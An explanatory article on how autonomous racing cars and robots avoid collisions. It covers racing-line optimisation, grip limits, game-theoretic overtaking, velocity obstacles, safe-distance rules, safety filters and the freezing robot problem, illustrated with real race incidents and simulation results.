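# Collision avoidance between autonomous vehicles on a shared track, and why simulated racing opponents race badly

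## What changes when a second car joins the track?

Collision avoidance between autonomous vehicles is the problem of getting several self-driving vehicles through the same space without contact, usually when each runs its own software and none can reliably predict what the others will do next. The problem arises in ordinary traffic and is harder in motor racing, where the cars run close together near the limit of their tyres' grip and every driver, human or program, competes to be in front. It also arises in racing video games, where computer-controlled opponents share a circuit with a human player.

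Betz, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge*, describe autonomous racing as a field that develops cars and software for high speeds, short reaction times and uncertain, adversarial surroundings. For years much of the work dealt with one car at a time. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, noted that racing methods often ignored obstacle avoidance or handled only stationary obstacles. Since then, Sony's GT Sophy has beaten top human players in traffic in a video game, and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) has run six full-size driverless cars in one race.

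### One car alone

The racing line is the fastest path round a track for a car driving one lap alone (*Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021). Through a typical corner, it starts at the outside edge of the road, touches the inside edge at the apex, and runs back to the outside. Using the full width of the road makes the bend gentler, so the car can go faster. Teams usually compute the line before the car drives, and a controller can then follow it as a reference.

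Lap time is distance divided by speed, added up over the lap. Kapania, Subosits and Gerdes (2019), in *A Sequential Two-Step Algorithm for Fast Generation of Vehicle Racing Trajectories*, write it as t = ∫ ds/U(s), where s is the distance along the path and U(s) is the speed at that point. A shorter path and a higher speed both reduce lap time, but they usually conflict because the gentler path through a corner, which allows more speed, tends to be longer. The Stanford group's algorithm alternates between adjusting the speed and the path. With the path fixed, it finds the highest possible speed at every point by capping the speed at what each corner allows, then working forwards to apply the car's acceleration limit and backwards to apply its braking limit. With the speeds fixed, it straightens the path as far as the track edges permit, then repeats both steps.

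On the 4.5 km Thunderhill circuit in California, the predicted lap time settled after four or five rounds. A driverless Audi TTS following the resulting line lapped in 138.6 seconds, compared with 139.2 for a line from an optimisation method that takes far longer to run and 137.7 for a professional driver's fastest lap. The three lines were several metres apart in places, including at some corners, so a car can take quite different lines and still lap within a second or two of the fastest time.

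What caps the speed in a corner is the grip limit: the largest total acceleration the tyres can supply, which cornering has to share with braking or accelerating. (Cornering counts as acceleration because the car's direction of travel changes even when its speed does not.) If a_x is the acceleration along the car's path and a_y the acceleration sideways, the simplest form of the limit is

a_x² + a_y² ≤ a_max²

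which engineers call the friction circle, after its shape on a graph.

In *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) report accelerations of about 20 m/s², both sideways and lengthways, for the modern single-seater that their team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) ran in 2024. That is about twice the acceleration of gravity and more than double what the Audi managed. The extra grip comes largely from downforce, the air pressure on the bodywork that pushes the tyres into the road. *Formula RL* (2021) gives the top cornering speed as √(μρ(g + F/m)), where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, ρ the radius of the bend, g gravity, F the downforce and m the car's mass. Downforce grows with speed, so the grip limit does too.

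Suppose a car that can reach 20 m/s² of total acceleration is using 19 m/s² to corner. It has √(20² − 19²) = √39, or about 6.2 m/s², left for braking, a little under a third of what it could manage in a straight line. It has only 1 m/s² left for turning more sharply. If something appears in its path at that moment, the car can neither stop quickly nor swerve. Slowing down frees up grip, because the sideways acceleration needed to follow a given arc is proportional to the square of the speed, but this takes time and distance.

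The circle is an idealisation. Engineers often use a g-g-v diagram, which shows the reachable accelerations at each speed. In *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits* (2026), an experimental study on a small-scale RoboRacer car, one such diagram is an ellipse with limits of 3 m/s² sideways and only 1 m/s² lengthways. The steering controllers stayed stable within these limits, which therefore reflect the software as well as the tyres. Software also restricted the Munich team's car, whose controller at first approximated the limit with a diamond. A diamond with its corners at 20 m/s² would leave the car in the example 1 m/s² for braking, instead of the 6.2 m/s² that the circle allows. Changing to an octagon improved the lap time significantly.

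The software that drives such a car runs in a loop, which roboticists call sense, plan, act. In the system Hoffmann and colleagues describe, laser scanners and radar find other cars up to 200 metres away. Satellite positioning, motion sensors and a stored map of the circuit give the position and speed of the ego car, the one the software is driving. A planner then generates a large set of candidate paths for the next four seconds and discards those that leave the track or require too tight a turn. It scores the rest using several weighted penalties, such as those for distance from the racing line and closeness to other cars, and passes the path with the lowest total to a controller, which works the steering, throttle and brakes. A car's policy is the complete rule that turns what it senses into what it does, whether engineers wrote that rule or a program learned it.

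In *GripMap*, Werner, Schwehn and colleagues (2025) timed a planner of this type on a laptop processor. One step, with 1,000 candidate paths, took about 0.16 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 m/s to travel 11 metres.

When a car is alone on the track, its team can correct many errors in advance because they recur. When the Munich car ran wide of its planned path at the same corner lap after lap, the engineers compensated by moving the track edge in the optimisation.

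### Adding the second car

Laps are much less repetitive with a second car on the track, because the gap between the cars and the place where they meet change from lap to lap. There is also little time to react. On a straight with warm tyres, braking from 70 m/s to a stop at a steady 20 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds and about 122 metres, so a car that detects a stationary obstacle 200 metres ahead has roughly one second before it must brake.

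Two cars side by side cannot both touch the same apex, so the racing line has room for only one of them, and an overtaking car must take a slower path for part of the manoeuvre. For example, a car with 20 m/s² of grip can take a bend of 100 metres' radius at about 45 m/s. On a tighter inside path of 80 metres' radius, with 15% less grip, its limit drops to about 37 m/s.

The loss of grip in that example is realistic. Werner and colleagues explain that passing cars lay rubber on the racing line, which raises its grip, while dust and tyre debris collect where fewer cars go. They cite measurements in which grip differed by more than half across a circuit, sometimes within a single stretch of track.

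In the 2023 final of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a driverless race series, the TUM car tried to pass a rival from the team PoliMOVE in a fast banked turn at Las Vegas. A temporary rule limited PoliMOVE to about 69 m/s, while the TUM car could reach 78 m/s. PoliMOVE kept to the inside, so the TUM car had to pass on the outside. Its planner's cost function gave more weight to keeping away from the other car and cornering smoothly than to staying near the racing line, so the planner chose a path high up the banking, where dust made grip about 35% lower than the software assumed. The TUM car spun out of the race without touching the other car, but the cost term meant to prevent contact had helped put it on the dusty surface.

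Werner and colleagues later replayed the incident in simulation, giving the planner a map of grip at each point of the track, which nobody had on the day. The car entered the turn up to 7 m/s slower, stayed lower on the banking and did not spin, but it was still behind PoliMOVE at the comparable moment. Teams know least about grip off the racing line, where overtaking happens. When the team used such a map in Abu Dhabi the following year, it had driving data only for the racing line and filled in the rest by rule of thumb.

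The main change is that the other car can react to what the ego car does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. To kick the rock, one needs to know its weight, the slope and a few other things, none of which depend on one's plans. The person may see the kick coming and step aside, or kick first. A stalled car on the racing line is like the rock, but a moving rival is like the person. If the ego car edges to the inside before a corner, the rival may brake early, turn in to close the gap, or concede. Because the ego car's move can change the rival's path, a forecast of that path that leaves out the move can be wrong.

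### What each driver stands to gain

How hard it is to share a track depends on how far the drivers' interests agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts situations on this basis, from pure common interest, where whatever is better for one party is better for all, to pure conflict, where one party's gain is always the other's loss. Between these extremes is a broad range of situations with mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly clash. Racing falls in this range because neither driver gains from a crash, but only one can take the corner first.

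Liniger and Lygeros put numbers on this for miniature cars 12 centimetres long. Each car picks one of a few possible paths through a short piece of track, and its payoff is its progress in metres. In one version of their game, a collision gives both cars a payoff of −1. Leaving out the paths that run off the track, their worked example comes down to four outcomes:

| | Follower takes the outer path | Follower takes the middle path |
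|---|---|---|
| **Leader takes the outer path** | leader 0.83, follower 0.81 | leader 0.83, follower 0.86 |
| **Leader takes the middle path** | leader 0.88, follower 0.81 | crash: both −1 |

A driver's best response is the best choice given what the other driver does. If the follower takes the outer path, the leader's best response is the middle one, worth 0.88 against 0.83. If the follower takes the middle path, the leader's best response is to avoid it. In a Nash equilibrium, no driver can gain by changing only their own choice. Lin and Tian (2025) state this condition formally in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*: for every vehicle i, u_i(s_i*, s_others*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_others*) for every alternative s_i, where u_i is the vehicle's payoff and the starred choices are the equilibrium.

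The table has two equilibria. In one, the leader takes the middle path and the follower goes round; in the other, they swap. Both avoid a crash, but each driver prefers the equilibrium that gives them the middle path, and the theory does not settle who gets it. If each driver acts on their preferred equilibrium, both take the middle path and collide.

The leader's best choice in the table also depends heavily on the crash penalty, which an engineer chooses. With the penalty at −1, the leader gains 5 centimetres by taking the middle path if the follower keeps out, and loses 1.83 metres' worth of payoff if not. The path is therefore worth taking only if the chance of the follower being there is below about 2.7%. With the penalty at −10, that threshold falls below half a percent. A setting of this kind can account for much of what looks like boldness or timidity in a driverless car.

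A race between two cars is a game of mixed motives rather than pure conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that in a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Designers can then build a strong player without knowing whom it will meet. Mixed motives remove that guarantee, and a policy that is excellent against one rival may crash into another.

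Racing drivers may not always lose from a crash. Liniger and Lygeros assume that they do, but this depends on the scoring. A championship leader who would lose the title by finishing behind a particular rival could benefit if both cars retire. Extra cars on the track, however, give drivers a reason to cooperate, because two cars that fight through every corner lose time to whoever is chasing them. Dafoe and colleagues make the general point that adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the third.

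### Who runs the other car

The same two cars on the same stretch of tarmac pose different problems depending on who controls them.

When one operator controls every car, as with a fleet, the cars share the same goals and the problem is cooperative. It can be easy if they have a working radio link, because one car can announce its path for the rest to plan around, and no car would gain by announcing a false one. But when there is no time to communicate, cars with the same goals can still choose incompatible ways of reaching them. Hammond and colleagues give the example of driving on the left or on the right, where either convention is safe if everyone follows it but a mixture is disastrous.

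Cars in road traffic have different owners and destinations, but Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on one road as having nearly the same goal, because the harm from a collision is so much greater than the gain from a risky overtake. Lanes, indicators and the law provide much of the remaining coordination. Some conflict still occurs, though. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a driver will let another car into the lane only if that car will cross it rather than stay in it, but the other driver has no easy way to promise that. Dafoe and colleagues also report that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive people, even drivers who only inched forward at a junction.

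Racing is competitive, so a planner cannot count on the minimum of cooperation that road software may assume. There are no lanes, and nobody signals a change of direction. A car that gives way every time will finish undamaged but last. Liniger and Lygeros warn that planning against a worst-case opponent, one that always does the worst thing possible, can also make a car too defensive to race. They instead treat the rival as selfish but unwilling to crash. This leaves the ego car room to attempt a pass, but makes its safety depend on having judged the other driver correctly.

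## How can vehicles avoid each other without communicating?

A car that receives no messages can still measure the positions and speeds of the cars around it. The standard avoidance methods combine those measurements with an assumption about what the other vehicle will do next. Most also make an assumption about how quickly the ego car can brake or turn, which is often the less reliable of the two near the grip limit.

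### Velocity obstacles

Fiorini and Shiller, in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, assume that the other vehicle will keep its current velocity, meaning both its speed and its direction. The velocity obstacle is the set of all velocities that would then bring the ego vehicle into a collision at some future time. For two discs, the construction has four steps:

1. Shrink the ego disc to a point and enlarge the other disc by the ego disc's radius. The discs touch exactly when the point reaches the edge of the enlarged disc.
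2. Subtract the other disc's velocity from the ego disc's. This gives the relative velocity, which is how the ego disc appears to move if the other one stands still.
3. Draw the two lines from the point that just graze the enlarged disc. Any relative velocity between them leads to a collision. Fiorini and Shiller call this wedge the collision cone.
4. Add the other disc's velocity to everything in the wedge. The shifted wedge is the velocity obstacle.

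If R is the combined radius of the discs and d the distance between their centres, the wedge extends arcsin(R/d) on each side of the line joining the centres.

The ego vehicle must pick a velocity that it can reach and that lies outside every other vehicle's wedge. Fiorini and Shiller work out which velocities the vehicle's acceleration allows within the next time step, and remove those that lie in a wedge. The remaining velocities take the vehicle in front of the other one, behind it, or away from it. The vehicle repeats the calculation at regular intervals, because the others may change course. This method is rather cautious, since it rules out velocities that would cause a collision only in the distant future, so Fiorini and Shiller suggest counting only the obstacles with which a collision is imminent.

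Suppose two discs with a combined radius of 2 metres are 40 metres apart, centre to centre, and close head-on at 20 m/s. The wedge extends arcsin(2/40), or about 2.9 degrees, to each side. Tilting the relative velocity by that much takes about 1 m/s of relative sideways speed. When the discs draw level two seconds later, their centres are 2 metres apart, just enough to clear. If the discs wait one second before swerving, they need 2 m/s of sideways speed, and if they wait one and a half seconds, they need about 4 m/s.

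### Splitting the correction

If only one disc can steer, it has to supply the whole 1 m/s. If both can, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other:

| What the discs do | Relative sideways speed | Distance between centres when level |
|---|---|---|
| Each leaves it to the other | 0 | 0 (they collide) |
| Each supplies 0.5 m/s, to opposite sides | 1 m/s | 2 m (they just clear) |
| Each supplies 1 m/s, to opposite sides | 2 m/s | 4 m, if they keep it up |
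| Both move towards the same side at the same speed | 0 | 0 (they collide) |

The discs in the third row do not stay on their new courses, as van den Berg, Lin and Manocha show in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*. Once both have swerved, each detects the other moving aside at 1 m/s and calculates that it can safely go straight again. Both straighten up, which puts them back on a collision course, so at the next calculation both swerve again. This repeats until they reach each other. Their sideways separation grows at about 1 m/s on average, so in this idealised case they might pass with almost no margin and a lot of steering.

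The remedy is for each agent to make half the correction. A new velocity is allowed if it is the average of the agent's current velocity and some velocity outside the ordinary velocity obstacle. Formally, the reciprocal velocity obstacle (RVO) that agent B presents to agent A is the set of new velocities v′ for which 2v′ − v_A lies in the ordinary velocity obstacle, where v_A is A's current velocity. In the example, the average of no sideways speed and 1 m/s is 0.5 m/s, and the two discs' halves add up to the required 1 m/s. This also stops the weaving, because when A's and B's velocities change by equal and opposite amounts, the reciprocal obstacle stays where it was and the old, straight-ahead velocity is still forbidden at the next calculation.

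Making half the correction each is enough only if the agents pass on compatible sides. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that they will if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. If the discs approached exactly head-on, the velocities to the left and right would be equally close, so the discs would also need a convention such as keeping right. The agents can also split the correction unequally, such as 80% and 20%, provided that both know the split. If each disc believed that its share was 30%, they would be only 1.2 metres apart when level.

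In a simulation where 12 discs each crossed a circle to the opposite side, ordinary velocity obstacles produced chaotic paths, while the reciprocal version produced smooth paths without collisions. The method ran in real time with 1,000 agents. When a crowd left no permitted velocity, the program chose the velocity with the lowest penalty. The penalty was higher for velocities that would lead to a collision sooner or that differed more from the preferred velocity.

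Van den Berg and others later developed optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). It finds the smallest change in relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time and assigns half of that change to each agent. It then draws a straight line through the agent's adjusted velocity, and the agent may choose any velocity on the far side. Each neighbour adds one line, and finding the best velocity on the permitted side of every line is a small, fast calculation.

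RVO assumes that the other agent follows the same rule. Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* describes a test in which a robot using RVO among real pedestrians behaved erratically and sometimes failed to respond to a person walking straight at it. Noisy tracking was partly to blame, but people also do not choose their velocities the way RVO assumes. A racing rival has even less reason than a pedestrian to make half the correction. If the rival does nothing, an RVO car adds half of the remaining correction at each recalculation, so it may still get clear, but only after steering later and harder than necessary.

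Limited grip also makes avoidance harder. The discs in the 12-agent test had no limit on acceleration. If the two discs had only 1 m/s² to spare, like the cornering car described earlier, each would take half a second to build up 0.5 m/s, and they would be 1.75 metres apart when level instead of 2. After recalculating, both discs could turn for longer to make up the shortfall, but two cars with no grip left could not. Cars also cannot simply slide sideways, which is why *Velocity obstacles for car-like mobile robots* uses pairs of speed and path curvature. Once the front tyres reach their limit, turning the wheel further no longer tightens the curve.

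### Keeping a safe distance

On a road, a car avoids the one ahead mainly by staying far enough behind it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give a formula for that distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye that expresses a driver's legal duty of care mathematically. The researchers wanted provable safety because road testing is so slow. Showing by test mileage alone that a car causes less than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

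The formula covers the worst case that a following driver can reasonably expect. The leader brakes as hard as it is assumed to be able to. The follower takes a reaction time ρ to respond, and may even accelerate during it, then brakes until both cars have stopped. The gap must be at least

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_acc is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the reaction time, b_r is the braking that the rear car guarantees to apply, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers while reacting, the third its braking distance, and the last the leader's braking distance.

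Two racing cars are travelling at 70 m/s, one behind the other, and the follower holds its speed for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds before braking. If both brake at 15 m/s², their braking distances are equal and the follower needs a gap of 70 × 0.3 = 21 metres. If the follower manages only 12 m/s², it needs 204 metres to stop against the leader's 163, and the safe gap grows to about 62 metres. A modest difference in brakes or tyres therefore adds more to the gap here than the reaction time does. If the follower can brake at 15 m/s² but is still gaining speed at 5 m/s² during its reaction, the gap it needs grows from 21 metres to 28.

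A car that is too close to the one in front must respond within ρ and then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car doing this never hits the one in front, as long as the leader does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. The follower cannot know how hard the leader can brake, so b_f has to be chosen, and they argue that regulators should choose it. A high value is safer but makes traffic impractical. If b_f were infinite, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and the weaker-braking car above would need a gap of 225 metres.

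Racing drivers follow much more closely than the formula allows because they expect the leader to slow for corners, while the formula leaves room for it to brake to a halt. If the leader slows only from 70 to 40 m/s, a follower with the same brakes and reaction time loses 9 metres of gap instead of 21. The follower can lose even less if it knows the braking point. But following this closely is safe only if the leader behaves as expected and doesn't spin or break down.

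The formula also treats braking ability as a fixed number, but a car cannot brake as hard while cornering. The cornering car described earlier has only 6.2 m/s² left for braking, about half the example's 12. If it is doing 70 m/s, stays on the same arc and keeps the same total grip, it must travel about 42 metres, slowing to 64 m/s, before it can brake at 12. The guarantee does not hold over that distance, even with perfect sensors and a perfect driver. The rest of the RSS model measures sideways movement from lanes, which a race track does not have, and racing has its own rules about how much room a driver must leave.

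### States with no way out

An inevitable collision state, as *Inevitable collision states* defines it, is one from which the vehicle will eventually collide, whatever it does. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. A planner that checks only whether the vehicle's next position is free would accept that state.

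The region grows quickly with speed. If a stopped car blocks the whole width of a straight, the ego car cannot avoid a collision from any position within its braking distance. For a car that brakes at 20 m/s², doubling the speed from 35 to 70 m/s increases that distance from about 31 metres to 122. Software that overestimates the grip makes the region too small. With 35% less grip than expected, as on the dusty banking at Las Vegas, the true braking distance at 70 m/s is 188 metres. A car 150 metres away could no longer avoid the collision, but its software would still class it as safe.

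Moving obstacles make the definition harder to use, because whether a collision is inevitable depends on what they do. Allowing for everything they could physically do is impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on a motorway, which can do nothing to guarantee that its neighbours will not hit it. A car that refused ever to be in that position could not drive in traffic. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the set of inevitable collision states in crowds is often so large that a robot has to stop and wait too frequently. They replace the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability of collision, so that the robot can keep moving at an accepted level of risk.

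### Safety filters

A racing team may want to keep its aggressive planner and add a separate check that steps in only when necessary. A control barrier function is one way to build such a safety filter. Engineers choose a quantity h, calculated from the state of the car and its surroundings, that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

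where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as the margin runs out, so h never becomes negative. At each step the filter takes the planner's command and finds the closest command that satisfies the inequality. If the original command already does, the filter leaves it alone.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) apply this to cruise control in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. They require a gap of 1.8 seconds, so h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance to the car in front and v is the follower's speed. Suppose the follower is doing 22 m/s, the leader is doing 10 m/s, and α(h) = 0.5h. At 100 metres, h is 60.4 and the filter permits acceleration up to 10 m/s², more than the car could produce. At 60 metres, h is 20.4 and the follower must brake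 at 1 m/s² or harder. At 45 metres, it must brake at about 5 m/s² or harder.

That calculation can require harder braking than the car is capable of. In the first simulation by Ames and colleagues, the follower kept its distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration, because the program had no limit on wheel force. They then built the braking limit into h, so that a state counts as safe only if permitted braking can still preserve the gap. This makes the barrier similar to the concept of inevitable collision states.

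*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage et al., 2026) trains a neural network to recognise states from which a simulated small-scale race car can no longer avoid a collision. It labels a state safe if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres would keep the car clear for 1.5 seconds. Below 1 m/s, 0.34% of the states in which the car was still clear of an obstacle failed this test. Above 4 m/s, 4.37% failed.

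They then tested several filters on 200 cluttered track layouts. At 4 m/s, the planner alone hit something or left the track in 12 of them. With the learned filter, it did so in none. A conventional barrier function, derived from a simple car model that assumes the tyres never slip, gave 70 unsafe runs, so a filter with the wrong model of the car was far worse than no filter.

The learned filter fails at 6 m/s, when the front tyres saturate, meaning they can supply no more sideways force. Its estimate of how steering affects safety then changes sign, and it steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that looking one step ahead cannot fix this and that the filter needs to plan further. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) takes that approach with miniature cars, using a detailed model of tyre forces to plan a complete backup path. However,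 planning further ahead takes more computing time, which is limited in a racing car.

Sometimes no command satisfies all of a filter's conditions. *Autonomous Racing with Multiple Vehicles using a Parallelized Optimization with Safety Guarantee* (2021) describes this risk in an earlier racing controller that relied on barrier functions without a separate planner. Vamsi and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the program break the learned safety condition at a penalty, but never exceed the steering and motor limits. The program can therefore always return a command, though that command is not always guaranteed to be safe.

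### The freezing robot

The learned filter prevented crashes, but it also increased the number of runs where the car stalled in front of an obstacle, from 20 to 31. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the general form of this failure, which Trautman and Andreas Krause explained in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

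One cause is that uncertainty about a rival's position grows with time. Suppose a planner allows for a rival accelerating sideways at up to 5 m/s² in either direction. After one second the rival could be anywhere in a band 5 metres wide, and after two seconds the band is 20 metres wide, more than the width of a typical circuit. A planner that must stay out of the band will never try to pass.

Better forecasts do not necessarily help. Trautman and Patel argue that in a dense crowd a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk, because those paths may leave no gap wide enough. People get through because others make room for them as they approach. A forecast that ignores how the crowd responds to the robot misses the gaps that would open. But a robot that assumes everyone will give way is dangerously pushy. Trautman and Patel recommend predicting the robot's and the people's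 movements jointly, with each adjusting to the others.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) tested this in a busy university cafeteria, where a robot had to cross 6 metres of floor at lunchtime. Over 488 runs with several methods, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner (63% of 126 runs against 19% of 108, according to Trautman and Patel). This is fairly strong evidence that modelling cooperation helps, because the diners had not been told how to behave towards the robot. But racing drivers, unlike most diners, do not want to let another vehicle past.

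On a track, a car that freezes usually keeps moving but stays stuck behind a slower one. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated small-scale races for each of three filters. The filter designed only to avoid collisions kept 98.2% of races safe but made one overtake per race. A filter designed also to get ahead and stay ahead kept 98.0% safe and made 9.6 overtakes per race, and its average time for two laps was 97 seconds, down from 111. Most of the first filter's caution therefore did not make races safer. But the filter designed to get ahead and not necessarily stay ahead kept only 57% of races safe, so adding a goal to a filter is not enough by itself.

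Stopping is also a poor fallback at speed. A racing car cannot stop almost instantly and harmlessly, as a cafeteria robot can, and once stopped it is an obstacle for every car behind it.

### What messages would add

Most of the assumptions in these methods replace information that the other car's software already has and could send in a message. In the head-on example, one disc could announce that it will pass on the right, which settles both the side and the share. In the car-following example, the leader could transmit its braking command when it brakes. If the follower received and acted on it within 0.05 seconds, the required gap would shrink from 21 metres to 3.5 metres. If the leader also reported its braking ability, the follower would not have to guess b_f.

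However, an accurate warning doesn't help a car that is already too close, because grip limits how quickly it can brake or turn. Messages can also arrive late or get lost, so a car that relies on a 3.5-metre gap needs another way to stay safe when the link fails. Rivals may send false messages. A driver may gain a place by announcing a move to the inside and then going outside, so a sensible opponent would give such announcements little weight unless the rules punished false ones.

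A central coordinator could choose every car's path together, which would remove the mismatched expectations. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of cars. With ten candidate paths per car, two cars have 100 combinations and six cars have a million. Van den Berg and colleagues note that methods which plan for all the agents at once are mostly unsuitable for real-time use. A coordinator makes sense for a fleet with one owner and enough time to plan. In a race, it would also take over decisions that the teams are supposed to compete on.

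The Abu Dhabi league leaves those decisions to the cars. In *A2RL takes autonomous racing to the next level at Imola* (Wilde, 2026), Alessandro Tucci, an executive at the league's organiser, says that there are no sensors around the track and that each team's software drives on the data its own car receives. Every car carries the same seven cameras, three laser scanners and four radars. Tucci does not say whether the rules permit messages between cars. But without trackside sensors to locate its rivals, each car has to find them itself and predict what they will do.

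## How does a car plan a pass when the other car reacts?

Most racing software forecasts where the other cars will go, then plans around that forecast as if it were fixed. This approach, called predict-then-plan, is fast and works well when the rival does not react to the ego car. Game-theoretic planning instead works out the ego car's move and the rival's reaction together.

### Forecast first, then plan

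The Munich team's software for the 2024 A2RL makes one forecast for each rival. Because every competitor wants a fast lap, Hoffmann and colleagues start from a racing line computed before the race and adjust it with two ratios that stay fixed for the whole forecast. The first is the rival's position between the racing line and the track edge, so the software predicts that a car 40% of the way to the edge will stay 40% of the way. The second is the rival's speed as a share of the racing line's planned speed at that point. If a rival is far from the line, for instance in the middle of an overtake, the software instead predicts that it will keep its current distance from the edge.

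The planner then generates the four-second candidate paths described earlier. Some change speed as smoothly as possible, while others copy the braking points of the racing line. The planner discards paths that turn too tightly, leave the track, break a speed limit set by race control, or need more grip than the tyres have there. The grip check has a small tolerance.

The planner ranks the remaining paths using six weighted terms. Three penalise departures from the racing line's position, speed and curvature. The other three penalise small breaches of the acceleration limit, the risk of collision, and closeness to the rivals' forecast paths. A small breach of the acceleration limit does not rule a path out, because it may prevent a crash. For the closeness term, the planner draws an ellipse around each rival's position on its forecast path and enlarges it as speed rises. This gives little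 protection if the rival does not follow the forecast.

That happened in the attack-and-defend event, in which two cars raced each other twice and swapped starting order between runs. TUM's software predicted that the car ahead would aim for the apex and planned to follow it through turns 6 and 7. The rival braked earlier than predicted, and the cars collided.

The fixed speed ratio may have made early braking hard to anticipate. Suppose the racing line prescribes 70 m/s and a rival that has just started braking is down to 63. The ratio is now 90%, so the forecast shows the rival continuing at 90% of the prescribed speed and braking at the usual place. This is an inference from the method, as Hoffmann and colleagues say only that the rival braked early. Racing speeds leave little margin for such an error. If the rival brakes at 20 m/s² and the car behind starts braking equally hard 0.3 seconds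 later, the gap has already shrunk by 0.9 metres and the follower is 6 m/s faster. The gap then shrinks by another 6 metres for every second that both keep braking.

Before the final, the team simulated many overtakes with different interaction settings, and its software then made the winning pass. One crash is therefore weak evidence against predict-then-plan as a whole.

Weiss, Kulkarni and Behl (2025), in *DBF-MA*, tested how well the approach works with a perfect forecast. Their planner takes 256 candidate curves, each ending back on the racing line at least 15.6 metres ahead of the rival. It estimates each curve's chance of avoiding a collision, staying on the track and staying within the grip limit, then makes random changes to the best ones, for up to eight rounds. In 1,800 simulated attempts on three Formula 1 circuits, it completed 1,566 passes (87%), compared with 24 and 48 for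 two older planners.

The rival in these tests followed the racing line at 64% to 88% of full speed and never defended. Every planner was given the rival's true future path. Weiss and colleagues justify this setup partly by noting that current driverless series prohibit reactive blocking and weaving. Their planner still collided 14 times, which they attribute to planning that took longer than average and left the car following an outdated plan.

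A planner also has to choose which side to pass on. The paths between a left pass and a right pass hit the other car, so a program that improves a path by small adjustments can get stuck between the two. In *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026) describe a planner that chooses the side first, with a yes-or-no variable for each rival, and then works out the detailed path. It assumes that each rival keeps its current velocity.

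In simulation at the Laguna Seca circuit, removing the side-choosing step cut the share of 200-second runs without a collision or a trip off the track from 60% to 10%. When a learned policy adjusted how quickly the car's safety margin could shrink, removing the step cut that share from 50% to 20%. Over four tracks, the full system with the learned policy succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, against 58 for the best fixed settings. Choosing the side explicitly helps a lot, but it does not make the crude forecast safe, since a third of the runs still failed.

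### Working out the reply

A game-theoretic planner gives each car an objective that depends on both cars' paths, then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of paths where neither car can do better by changing only its own. Because two cars cannot occupy the same space, the paths available to each car also depend on the other's path, which makes the solution a generalised Nash equilibrium. The planner uses the rival's path from this solution as its forecast and its own car's path as the plan.

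Planners often search for the equilibrium by iterated best response. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SGTP*, use a version for several cars, which works as follows:

1. Give every car a rough starting path, using only a simple rule about keeping apart.
2. Take one car, hold all the other paths fixed, and look for its best path. Li and colleagues make 128 random variations of the car's latest steering and acceleration commands and simulate each for 1.2 seconds. They discard those that go too near the track edge or another car, and keep the cheapest of the rest.
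3. Do the same for every other car.
4. Repeat with the new paths. If nothing changes any more, every path is a best response to the others, so together they are an equilibrium.

Li and colleagues stop after two rounds, whether or not the paths have settled, and then let the ego car respond once more.

The order in which the cars update their plans can decide which one gets the better path. In Liniger and Lygeros's miniature-car game, described earlier, each car does better on the middle path than on the outer one, but they crash if both take it. Suppose both start on the outer path. If the leader updates first, it moves to the middle, the follower's best reply is to stay outside, and the search ends. If the follower updates first, it gets the middle path instead. If both update at once, they both move to the middle, then both move back to avoid the crash, and repeat this forever. Liniger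 and Lygeros note this cycle as a weakness of best-response methods.

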